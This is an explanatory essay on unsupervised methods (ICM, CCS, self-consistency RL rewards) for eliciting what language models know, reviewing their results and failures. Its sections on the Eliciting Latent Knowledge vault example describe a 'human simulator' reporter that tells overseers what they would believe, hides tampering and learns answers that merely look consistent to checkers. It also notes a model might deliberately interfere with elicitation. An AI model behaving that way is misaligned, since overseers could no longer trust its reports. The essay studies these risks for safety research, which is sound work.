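The first labelling has the highest score. The third favours honesty in conversation but cheating in code, so the labels in one half are poor predictors of those in the other. The last is the most predictable but contains two contradictory pairs, and the double sum penalises each pair twice. A large $\alpha$ would make that penalty less important, which is one reason the search also repairs contradictions directly.

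The second labelling reverses the first. It follows a rule just as strictly, but the rule is harmfulness and the statements use the word "harmless", so the model's understanding of that word makes the reversed labels less likely. ICM can use the ordinary meaning of the words in the task, whereas CCS can't tell true from false by its loss alone. Like AlexNet's labels for DINO, the words help specify which concept the user wants.

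### The search

There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ examples "True" or "False", far too many to score. ICM therefore builds up a good set gradually:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Choose another example, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical connection to those already labelled. The choice can also fall on a labelled example, so that the search can correct earlier mistakes.
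3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of all the current labels.
4. Repair any contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and adopt the best one if it improves the score.
5. Calculate the change in score, $\Delta$. If the score rose, keep the new labels. If it fell, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$ and otherwise go back to the old ones. Return to step 2.

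Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, a search technique modelled on the slow cooling of metal. Early on, the search can accept a worse set of labels on the way to a better one. The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, reaching about 1.3 at the thousandth iteration according to the published formula. A change that lowers the score by 5 points therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start, but only about a 2% chance at the thousandth iteration.

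The number of starting labels involves a trade-off. With none, the model has too little context about the task and performs close to chance. Starting with random labels on every example, or with the model's own first guesses, often left the search stuck in a poor solution. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues deliberately made all eight starting labels wrong in one test, final accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them.

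The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters, because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones. If the search scored the new label immediately, it might reject that label for causing contradictions. Instead, it first attempts repairs, which can change the old labels.

### Where the supervision comes from

It may seem strange that a model can improve by training on its own guesses. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it in terms of compression. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability:

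$$\log_2 P(a_1\mid s_1)+\log_2 P(a_2\mid s_2,s_1,a_1)+\cdots$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to question $s_1$, and so on. Each answer depends on the earlier ones, whereas in ICM each label depends on all the others, so ICM optimises a close relative of this quantity. An answer with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. A True/False label that the model can't predict at all therefore costs one bit, and one that it predicts with 90% confidence costs about 0.15. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description, given what the model already expects.

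Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to stop a learner from fitting noise, but which descriptions are short depends on the learner's prior expectations. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that the closest prior available in practice is a pretrained model, and that the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior".

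This guarantee is encouraging for concepts that the pretraining text covers well, but less so for others. It depends on how well the model's expectations match the truth, and there's no general reason to expect a good match on matters that no one has written about. The theorem also assumes a few correct labels, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when the argument extends to a method that uses none.

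### Results on familiar tasks

Wen, Ankner and colleagues first tested ICM on three public datasets. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges proposed answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on each kind of label, except in the CCS column, which gives the accuracy of a probe on the model's activations.

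| Task | True or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.0 |

The first column shows correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA. For Alpaca it shows human labels, each from one person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. ICM nearly matched correct labels and did better than individual human labels. It also outperformed labels from GPT-4o, a stronger model already trained extensively on human feedback. ICM beat CCS by a large margin, even though the researchers chose the network layer and probe direction that favoured CCS most.

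The researchers tested whether any fairly accurate set of labels would work as well as ICM's, since these models might simply tolerate wrong labels. They made labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but placed the mistakes at random, and these labels worked substantially worse. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on four other datasets. On two sets of opinion surveys, ICM labels led to scores about eight points higher than equally accurate labels that did not fit together.

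This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiments, where random mistakes in the labels did little harm to the student. The form of training may explain the difference. The weak-to-strong student was fine-tuned on thousands of labels, so random mistakes could cancel out. Both ICM comparisons put the labelled examples in a prompt, where the model has to guess the rule from far fewer of them.

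It is less clear how much of ICM's success depends on its elaborate search. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of the accuracy of a prompt with correctly labelled examples. On both Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning the model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. Anthropic similarly found that labels from a few rounds of "bootstrapping", in which a model's guesses become the examples in its next prompt, were often about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce.

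Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. A user without correct labels would not know when to stop. ICM also took a lot of compute, because the model has to re-evaluate every label so far at each step. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four high-end chips.

Their most serious criticism is that, on TruthfulQA, the consistency rule groups the answers to a question by whether they have the same *true* label. For example, the proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government all share one label. If the model recognises one of them as obviously wrong, the rule implies that the rest are wrong too. Some information from the correct labels may therefore have leaked into a supposedly unsupervised method. But when Wen, Ankner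 and colleagues removed the rule from TruthfulQA, results became only moderately worse, so any leak can't account for most of the improvement.

The claim of "matching true labels" also applies only to small training sets, of about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used more than ten times as many correct labels on GSM8K and Alpaca, scores rose by roughly another ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve with extra data. They did not test ICM on training sets that large.

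### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot. In the original search, the labelled conversations had to fit in one prompt, but some ran to thousands of words. So they divided the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on all but one part and used it to relabel the part left out. When two labels conflicted, they kept the one the model was more confident about. After repeating this for every part, they trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning.

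*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that this assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, on average matched one trained with high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants. That model presumably learned partly from human preferences, so its scores were probably not biased towards the unsupervised assistant.

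With 5,000 training comparisons, reward models trained on ICM's labels slightly outperformed those trained on human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on two difficult test sets, one of hard conversations and one of mathematics, but Claude 4 Sonnet trained on human labels reached 66%. The researchers explain that a model's latent capabilities limit what an unsupervised method can achieve. Here, the human labels apparently supplied information that ICM could not find in the model.

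### The reply on data contamination

All three public datasets were on the web before Llama's developers trained it. If the pretraining text contained the test questions and their answers, ICM might have recovered memorised answers rather than a general ability. Wen, Ankner and colleagues could not search Llama's pretraining text, but they give four reasons not to worry much.

They point out first that the base models performed near chance when asked directly, with accuracies of 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. This is weak evidence. ICM exists because direct questions can fail to bring out what a model has learned, and they can fail to bring out memorised answers too. The prompts also partly caused the low scores. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly.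 Adding four examples with random labels raised it by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

The second reason is that they turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into True/False tasks, so the test items don't look like the originals. But a model that has memorised the answer to a maths problem can use it to reject a wrong solution. The change to TruthfulQA is even smaller, since the original dataset already lists correct and incorrect answers. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a collection of reported cases, lists TruthfulQA as contaminated for Llama 2 13B. That model is older than the ones in the ICM experiments, but its successors were trained on later and larger collections of text.

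Third, most of the experiments used Llama rather than Qwen, which has a known leakage problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces surprising gains on maths benchmarks, some of them from random rewards, to contamination in Qwen2.5, and notes that such gains seldom appear in Llama. This evidence about Llama is indirect and comes from different benchmarks than the ones in these experiments.

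*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports a more direct check. Meta looked for sequences of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared in both a test question and the pretraining text. By this measure, 41% of GSM8K was contaminated. Meta then compared scores on the whole test with scores on the clean part, and estimated that contamination raised the 8B model's score by 0.0 points. This comparison measured how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges solutions, and the paper warns that such methods can miss cases of contamination. Still, the result supports the conclusion that contamination mattered little for GSM8K. Meta's published estimates don't include TruthfulQA.

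The last of the four reasons is the strongest. The conversations used to train Anthropic's assistants were not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text, so the model could not have memorised their labels.

Even so, the reply addresses only whether the *test items* were in the pretraining text. Pretraining leakage also includes other examples of the same kind of task, and the web contains many examples of people judging whether an answer is helpful or a calculation is correct. ICM depends on such examples, since it is based on the premise that pretrained models already have rich representations of important human concepts. Good results on a test set with no leaked items would therefore not show that ICM works for a concept that has no such examples in the pretraining text.

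### Guessing who wrote a blog post

The gender task mentioned earlier comes closer to superhuman knowledge. The model compares two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and decides which is more likely to be the man's. Wen, Ankner and colleagues hired five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing to do the same. They got 60% of 100 test pairs right. ICM reached 79.7%, against 80.5% with correct labels and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way, but ICM would still score higher.

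The posts come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers, gathered from blogger.com in August 2004. The collection is free to download, and each file name includes the blogger's self-reported gender. Both the posts and the answers were therefore available on the web, and none of the four points about contamination is specific to this dataset.

But memorisation is probably not the main explanation. A model that had memorised the answers should score well above 80%, and much simpler programs that could not have memorised them do about as well. In *Mining the Blogosphere*, Argamon, Koppel and colleagues analysed the same collection by counting words. Men used more articles and prepositions and wrote more about politics, business, religion and the internet. Women used more personal pronouns, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and swear words, and wrote more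 about conversations, home and romance. A classifier trained on the frequencies of function words and a thousand other informative words identified the blogger's gender 80.5% of the time.

That classifier learned from correct labels and had, on average, about 7,300 words from each blogger, so its score isn't directly comparable with ICM's on pairs of posts. But the classifier shows that much of the weak evidence in a post consists of small differences in how often the writer uses common words, which people are bad at adding up.

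Ordinary pretraining can also teach a language model to infer a writer's gender. When a model predicts a blog post word by word, the writer's gender changes the odds of phrases such as "my husband" or "when I was a boy". A model that has inferred the gender from earlier sentences will predict these phrases better, so training rewards the inference without any labels.

Some of this knowledge is stated outright in published research. *Effects of age and gender on blogging*, by Schler, Koppel and colleagues, reported that a blog's vocabulary can reveal its author's age and gender, and Argamon and colleagues published lists of the relevant words and topics. A model may well have learned the differences from both these descriptions and examples in bloggers' posts.

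Other research suggests that language models generally make this inference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models real Reddit profiles and asked for the writer's sex, location, income and other attributes. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of using people. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words, so that a third could reconstruct the activations from the description. For Claude models, the descriptions mentioned user traits such as gender when they could be inferred from the context. Gender thus appears to be part of how these models represent text, even when no one asks about it.

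If gender is so prominent, a good prompt should bring it out without ICM, and it mostly does. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% by asking Llama directly, compared with about 65% for Wen, Ankner and colleagues. Correctly labelled examples raised this to about 78%, slightly below the original figure. They suspect that differences in the prompt partly explain why their results differ from the original ones. In their experiments, only about three points were left for any elicitation method to recover, and simple bootstrapping recovered them. When they tried to run ICM on this task, the accuracy of its labels peaked at about 65% and then drifted down to 60%.

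Whichever figures are right, the test shows that a model can answer a question more accurately than humans without being given human labels. But the researchers could check this only because the bloggers knew and had recorded their own gender.

### A preference for poems about the sun

The desired concept was missing in the poem task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the experimenters preferred the poem that mentioned the sun but did not disclose this preference. With ICM's labels, Llama 3.1 70B did no better than chance at guessing which poem they preferred.

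Any language model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", and a few correctly labelled pairs would probably have been enough to teach the model the rule. If the search had arrived at a complete set of "sun" labels, they could also have scored well, because they contain no contradictions and the model might well have found them easy to predict from one another. But the same is true of labels that favour the longer poem, the sadder one or the one that rhymes. The search starts from eight random labels and the model's own idea of a better poem, neither of which would lead it to the "sun" rule.

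The only thing missing was a small amount of information about which concept to use. Picking one rule out of a thousand equally plausible ones takes about ten bits, which ten labelled pairs could in principle supply. This fits the finding in *Bits That Count* that elicitation often needs only a few bits. ICM gets those bits from the wording of the task, which here pointed to a different concept. Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, that people still have to provide something like a task description or a written set of principles.

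That is a problem for any superhuman concept that people have no word for, since nobody could name it in a prompt. One could ask a broader question, such as "which experiment is more likely to work?", and hope that the model uses whatever unnamed concepts help it to answer. But a familiar and slightly wrong concept, such as what most scientists would expect, might produce equally coherent labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes tests of this problem. The poem task did not run into it, because ICM's labels there were simply no better than chance.

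The poem task is also an extreme case of knowledge missing from the pretraining data, because the preference was a private whim. With an unproved theorem, people can at least specify that they want a proof. But ICM seems poorly suited to finding one, because each step uses only the model's probability for a label, with no room to work out a long argument. Wen, Ankner and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models have broad superhuman abilities, but a model would have to acquire those abilities before ICM could bring them out.

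## When a consistent answer is not the true one

CCS and ICM both look for labels that are consistent with each other, CCS in a model's activations and ICM in its predictions. True answers have to be consistent, but false answers can be too. An astrologer, for example, might answer a hundred questions about the influence of the planets without contradiction.

### A proof about the CCS loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-no property of a question. Take any such property, say whether the question has an even number of letters. Let $h$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability $p^+=h$ and the "No" version $p^-=1-h$. Its loss on every question is

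$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0+0$$

The bracket is $h-h$, and the second term vanishes because either $h$ or $1-h$ is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. Under the CCS loss, a probe that outputs "Yes" for every question with an even number of letters is therefore as good as one that answers every question correctly. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss, using a slightly corrected version of the loss.

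The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, and a model's activations may well have no direction that tracks the number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the consistency conditions don't favour truth, so if CCS finds truth, something else must be responsible, such as how prominent truth happens to be in the activations.

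### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods did this well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The two simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word instead. The results for CCS depended on each probe's random starting values, but a substantial share of the 50 probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

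A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the model's activations still contained the right answer. The unsupervised methods failed because another feature was more prominent.

The next experiment replaced "Banana" with a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion of each film instead of the reviewer's. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than tracking an opinion.

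That explanation doesn't work for a subtler experiment on sorting texts by topic. In the prompt, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but the prompt did not include her answer for the text being sorted. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answers for companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly continued to answer correctly.

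A method with stricter conditions, such as ICM, might well be unaffected by bananas and sheds. But Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have trouble with characters like Alice, because a language model has to simulate many people's beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent in much the same way as knowledge. This seems true of ICM too, since the labels that a conspiracy theorist would choose may be easy to predict from one another. ICM's main protection is that its task is worded in terms of what is true rather than what the theorist thinks.

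### What a human would believe

The most worrying possibility is that the consistent answers are the ones an ordinary person would give. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a year before CCS, using a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

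The designers want to extract this information, so they add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms.
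- The *human simulator* works out what a person who watched the video would believe.

The two agree whenever the person would be right, so they have the same loss on the training cases. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the designers most need the truth. If some training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them.

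A human simulator considers each video separately, so it might report tampering in one and miss it in a nearly identical one where the evidence is less obvious. Penalising such mismatches might help, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter could then learn to give whatever answers look consistent to the people checking. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. However, they call their argument "very far from watertight" and say that some check might still make honest answers the easiest ones to compute.

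"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that works in the worst case, so it counts any plausible failure against a proposal. Its argument therefore gives no estimate of how often real models would become human simulators, but it does show that a model could be one and still do well on questions people can answer.

### How many truth-like features are there?

In the companion post to the CCS paper, Collin Burns, who led the work, guessed that current models may represent only something like "what a human would say is true", while a superhuman model would also represent its own assessment of what is true. CCS might find either one. Burns argued that a model should have few of these "truth-like" features, because it is often useful to work out whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it, but seldom whether Bill Gates would. If so, researchers could find all the candidates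 by running something like CCS repeatedly, looking each time for a feature unlike the previous ones. They would then need only a few bits of information to choose the right one.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree and expect many truth-like features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. The number matters less than it seems, because choosing among 4,000 candidates takes only about 12 bits of information.

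A commenter on Burns's post raised the harder problem that a feature might represent a mix of beliefs, such as one group's on climate and another's on medicine. With two possible sides on each of 100 independent topics, there are $2^{100}$ combinations. Choosing one takes only 100 bits of information, but nobody could list all the candidates first. The obvious way to get each bit is to use a question on which the candidates disagree and whose answer somebody knows, but there are no such questions about knowledge that nobody has.

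Burns proposed getting the bits without labels by using questions that are too hard for people. On these, "what a human would say" should be near 50/50, since a human wouldn't know, while the model's own view should be confident. But people are often confident and wrong, as TruthfulQA's collection of misconceptions shows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another way such a test could fail, in response to a similar proposal. A human simulator could pick at random one of the situations that fit the visible evidence, then answer as if it were real. Its answers would be as definite as an honest reporter's, so it could presumably pass Burns's test too. Neither the test nor this way around it seems to have been tried on a real model.

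### Distracting features

The most thorough experiments on these worries are in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because the data contained no feature more salient than truth, the training examples were evenly divided between true and false, and every question had an answer the model could give.

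The experiments used base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for most of those described here and 70 billion for the questions without answers. The models judged each statement without writing out reasoning. The unsupervised methods included CCS, PCA (a probe along the direction of greatest variation), and bootstrapped prompting, which stood in for ICM. The experiments also tested *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which a probe learns from correct labels on an easy task and is then applied to a harder one. Here the easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger.

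The setup slightly favoured the unsupervised probes. The researchers took activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on the ordinary maths data, and they used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem from GSM8K. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution, for example by adding exclamation marks, usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of the three features to the model.

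The same thing happened with features that occur naturally, not just with artificial additions like professors' opinions and exclamation marks. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better. Similarly, in a collection of comments on news sites, most methods picked out toxic comments at least as well as sexually explicit ones, even when the prompt asked for the explicit ones.

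These results weaken one of the better arguments for ICM and its relatives, that the wording of the task leads the model to the concept the user wants. The prompts named the concept plainly, but apparently that isn't always enough when another concept is more salient, even if the named concept is as familiar as factual accuracy.

### Unbalanced data

A user without labels can't know how many of the training examples are true. This is a particular problem for CCS, which subtracts one average from the "Yes" versions of the claims and another from the "No" versions. If half the claims are true, each group contains as many true statements as false ones, so truth cancels out of the averages. But if every claim is true, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so the subtraction removes the difference between true and false that CCS is meant to find.

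As a simplified example, suppose a model's activations are +1 along some direction for true statements and −1 for false ones. After the subtraction, the variation along that direction is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of claims that are true. The value of $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 when half the claims are true, 0.09 when 90% are and zero when all are. As the share rises above half, a method that looks for the direction of greatest variation therefore becomes more likely to find a direction that doesn't track truth.

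Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. With only correct solutions in training, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, they did as well as with balanced data or better. This is strange because the argument about averages applies equally to both cases, so both should have failed. One possibility is that the model represented some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, so the subtraction left some useful variation, but Canavan and colleagues didn't test this.

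The second case may be more typical of knowledge beyond what people have, since most new conjectures are probably false. But the result comes from one dataset of school maths and nobody can explain it, so depending on it would be unwise.

The difficulty comes more from the lack of labels than from the imbalance. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studied probes trained on correct labels with only one to ten positive examples (examples of the thing to detect). Adding many negative examples, instead of keeping the training set balanced, slightly improved the best probes. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, the average gain was 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for MASK, a test of honesty in language models.

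### Questions with no right answer

Some questions have no answer that a model could know, and a good method should express uncertainty about them. Burns's proposal relies on similar behavior, because it treats confidence as a sign that the model knows something people don't.

To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They wanted scores near the top for correct solutions, near the bottom for incorrect ones and in the middle for opinions. They measured success by a quantity called relative confidence:

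$$C=\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Here $G$ is the set of scores for maths, $P$ is the set for politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If a method scored every correct solution +1, every incorrect one −1 and every opinion 0, $C$ would be 100%. If it instead scored half the opinions +1 and half −1, as though they were also right or wrong, $C$ would be 50%.

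No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. Some of these methods scored a correct maths solution higher than an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but they were about as confident on the political opinions as on the maths.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics, which is a perfectly consistent way to divide the data. Canavan and colleagues concede that their mixture was unrealistic and made this mistake easy. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct, treating a political outlook as a set of facts. This problem seems more general. One liberal opinion predicts another well, so these labels are coherent in roughly the sense that ICM rewards, although there was no truth for them to reflect.

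### Two attempts at a remedy

Canavan and colleagues also tried two improvements. The first combined many probes in an *ensemble*, in the hope that at least some of them would track truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, which were either random directions or the main directions of variation in the activations. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples. The second improvement combined unsupervised training with the labelled number comparisons. The unsupervised part was meant to find concepts that were salient in the hard task, and the easy labels were meant to rule out the wrong ones. The researchers either trained one probe on both signals or gave more weight to ensemble members that did well on the easy task.

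Both ideas sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three challenges. For instance, ensembles built from the main directions of variation were the only methods to avoid the political distraction in LIAR, but they did not avoid the toxicity distraction in the news comments.

Combining probes can cancel out errors that differ from probe to probe, but if most of the probes respond to political leaning, their consensus will too. Easy labels can only rule out a concept that gives wrong answers on the easy task. Statements about which number is larger have no political leaning, so they provide little evidence against a probe that tracks political leaning. The vault example suggests a worse case, because "what a human would believe" gives the right answer to every easy question, so no number of easy labels would provide evidence against it.

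The study has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, such as weak-to-strong training. Bootstrapping also enforces logical consistency less directly than ICM does. The study did not try more sophisticated consistency conditions, or a rough first classifier to rebalance the data. It also left out the possibility that a model might deliberately interfere with attempts to extract what it knows. The Llama models are much weaker than the best models of 2026. Truth could be more salient in a stronger model, although such a model would presumably also represent what people believe more accurately.

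### Failures that nobody would notice

The consistent answers in these experiments were not the true ones, even though people constantly write about factual accuracy. Knowledge that no text contains lacks that advantage. If no writer knows the answer to a question, what people write about it depends on what they believe, and training to predict their text rewards a model for representing those beliefs. The true answer would help the model predict the text only if it affected the text in some other way. For example, an unrecognised side effect of a drug might do so if patients described the symptoms online without knowing the cause.

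Christiano and colleagues point out that the direct translator's task is harder if a model understands the world through concepts that people lack, because it has to convert those concepts into ours. The human simulator's task is no harder, because it depends only on how people think. If training favours simpler solutions, it may therefore favour the human simulator most strongly where the model's knowledge is furthest from ours.

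An unsupervised method may miss knowledge that a simple probe could read, because the knowledge is not salient enough. When Farquhar and colleagues used the model T5-11B to sort texts by topic, a probe trained on correct labels solved the task, but every unsupervised method they tried scored around chance. If no one knew the answers, there would be no labels to train the probe or to show that the unsupervised methods were at chance.

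Researchers found all the failures in this section because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, a probe that had learned expert opinion instead of the truth would look excellent, because it would be consistent, confident and right about everything experts could check, and wrong only where the experts were. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a system for catching AIs that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method behind that system were inadequate, people might not find out until the system failed catastrophically.

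Some checks can be run without knowing the correct answers. For example, one can add an irrelevant sentence, such as a professor's opinion, and see whether the method's labels change. If they do, the method is not tracking truth alone. But passing this test shows only that the method ignores that particular distraction. The test also doesn't help with choosing a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tried three reasonable prompts for TruthfulQA on Chinchilla and got noticeably different accuracies, and they needed the correct labels to tell which prompt was best.

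Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the ICM paper, is more optimistic. In an online comment, Wen wrote that unsupervised methods "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime", and that certain superhuman tasks have workarounds that provide objective answers. For instance, researchers can check a forecast after the event, and a computer can check a formal proof. In fields where such tests exist, they could expose a method that only repeats expert opinion. Trusting the same method in a field without them would require a further assumption, because a concept that is salient in mathematics may not be salient in history.

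## Reasoning models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

CCS and ICM judge each claim in a single step. A reasoning model writes out its working before it gives a final answer, so it can attempt problems that can't be solved in one step. Reinforcement learning normally improves this working by scoring the results against a list of correct answers. In 2025, several research groups replaced the list with a measure of how much the model agrees with itself, either across many attempts at a question or within one attempt. This reward needs no labels, so it could in principle train a model on questions that nobody can answer. But like CCS and ICM, it can favor false answers if they are consistent.

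### Majority vote

The simplest of these rewards treats the model's most common answer as correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the program follows these steps:

1. Sample 64 solutions from the model and extract the final answer from each.
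2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the solutions, and give each one a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the weights so that the rewarded solutions become more likely.

The program goes through the test many times (80 for one set of competition problems) and takes a new vote on each pass, so the labels can improve as the model does.

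Step 4 uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares solutions to the same question. If $u_i$ is the reward of solution $i$ in a group of $G$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i=\frac{u_i-\operatorname{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}{\operatorname{std}(u_1,\dots,u_G)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so any score that ranks solutions can serve as a reward.

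### Self-certainty and entropy

A vote requires short answers that a program can compare, which rules out most computer code and prose. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead reward the model's confidence while it writes. Their method, Intuitor, uses the probabilities that the model gives to every token that could come next. It measures how far these are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

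$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p(j\mid q,o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the solution, $|o|$ is its length in tokens, $o_{<i}$ is the part written before token $i$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a self-certainty of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61. Intuitor samples seven solutions to each problem and uses the self-certainty of each as its reward in GRPO.

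Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use entropy, an older measure of uncertainty. For the next token it is

$$H=-\sum_{j\in V}p(j)\log p(j)$$

In the two-token example, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 to 0.06 as the probabilities become more lopsided. Agarwal and colleagues reduced entropy in three ways. They fine-tuned a model on its own unlabelled solutions to lower the entropy directly, used negative entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning, and sharpened the probabilities while the model was writing, without changing its weights.

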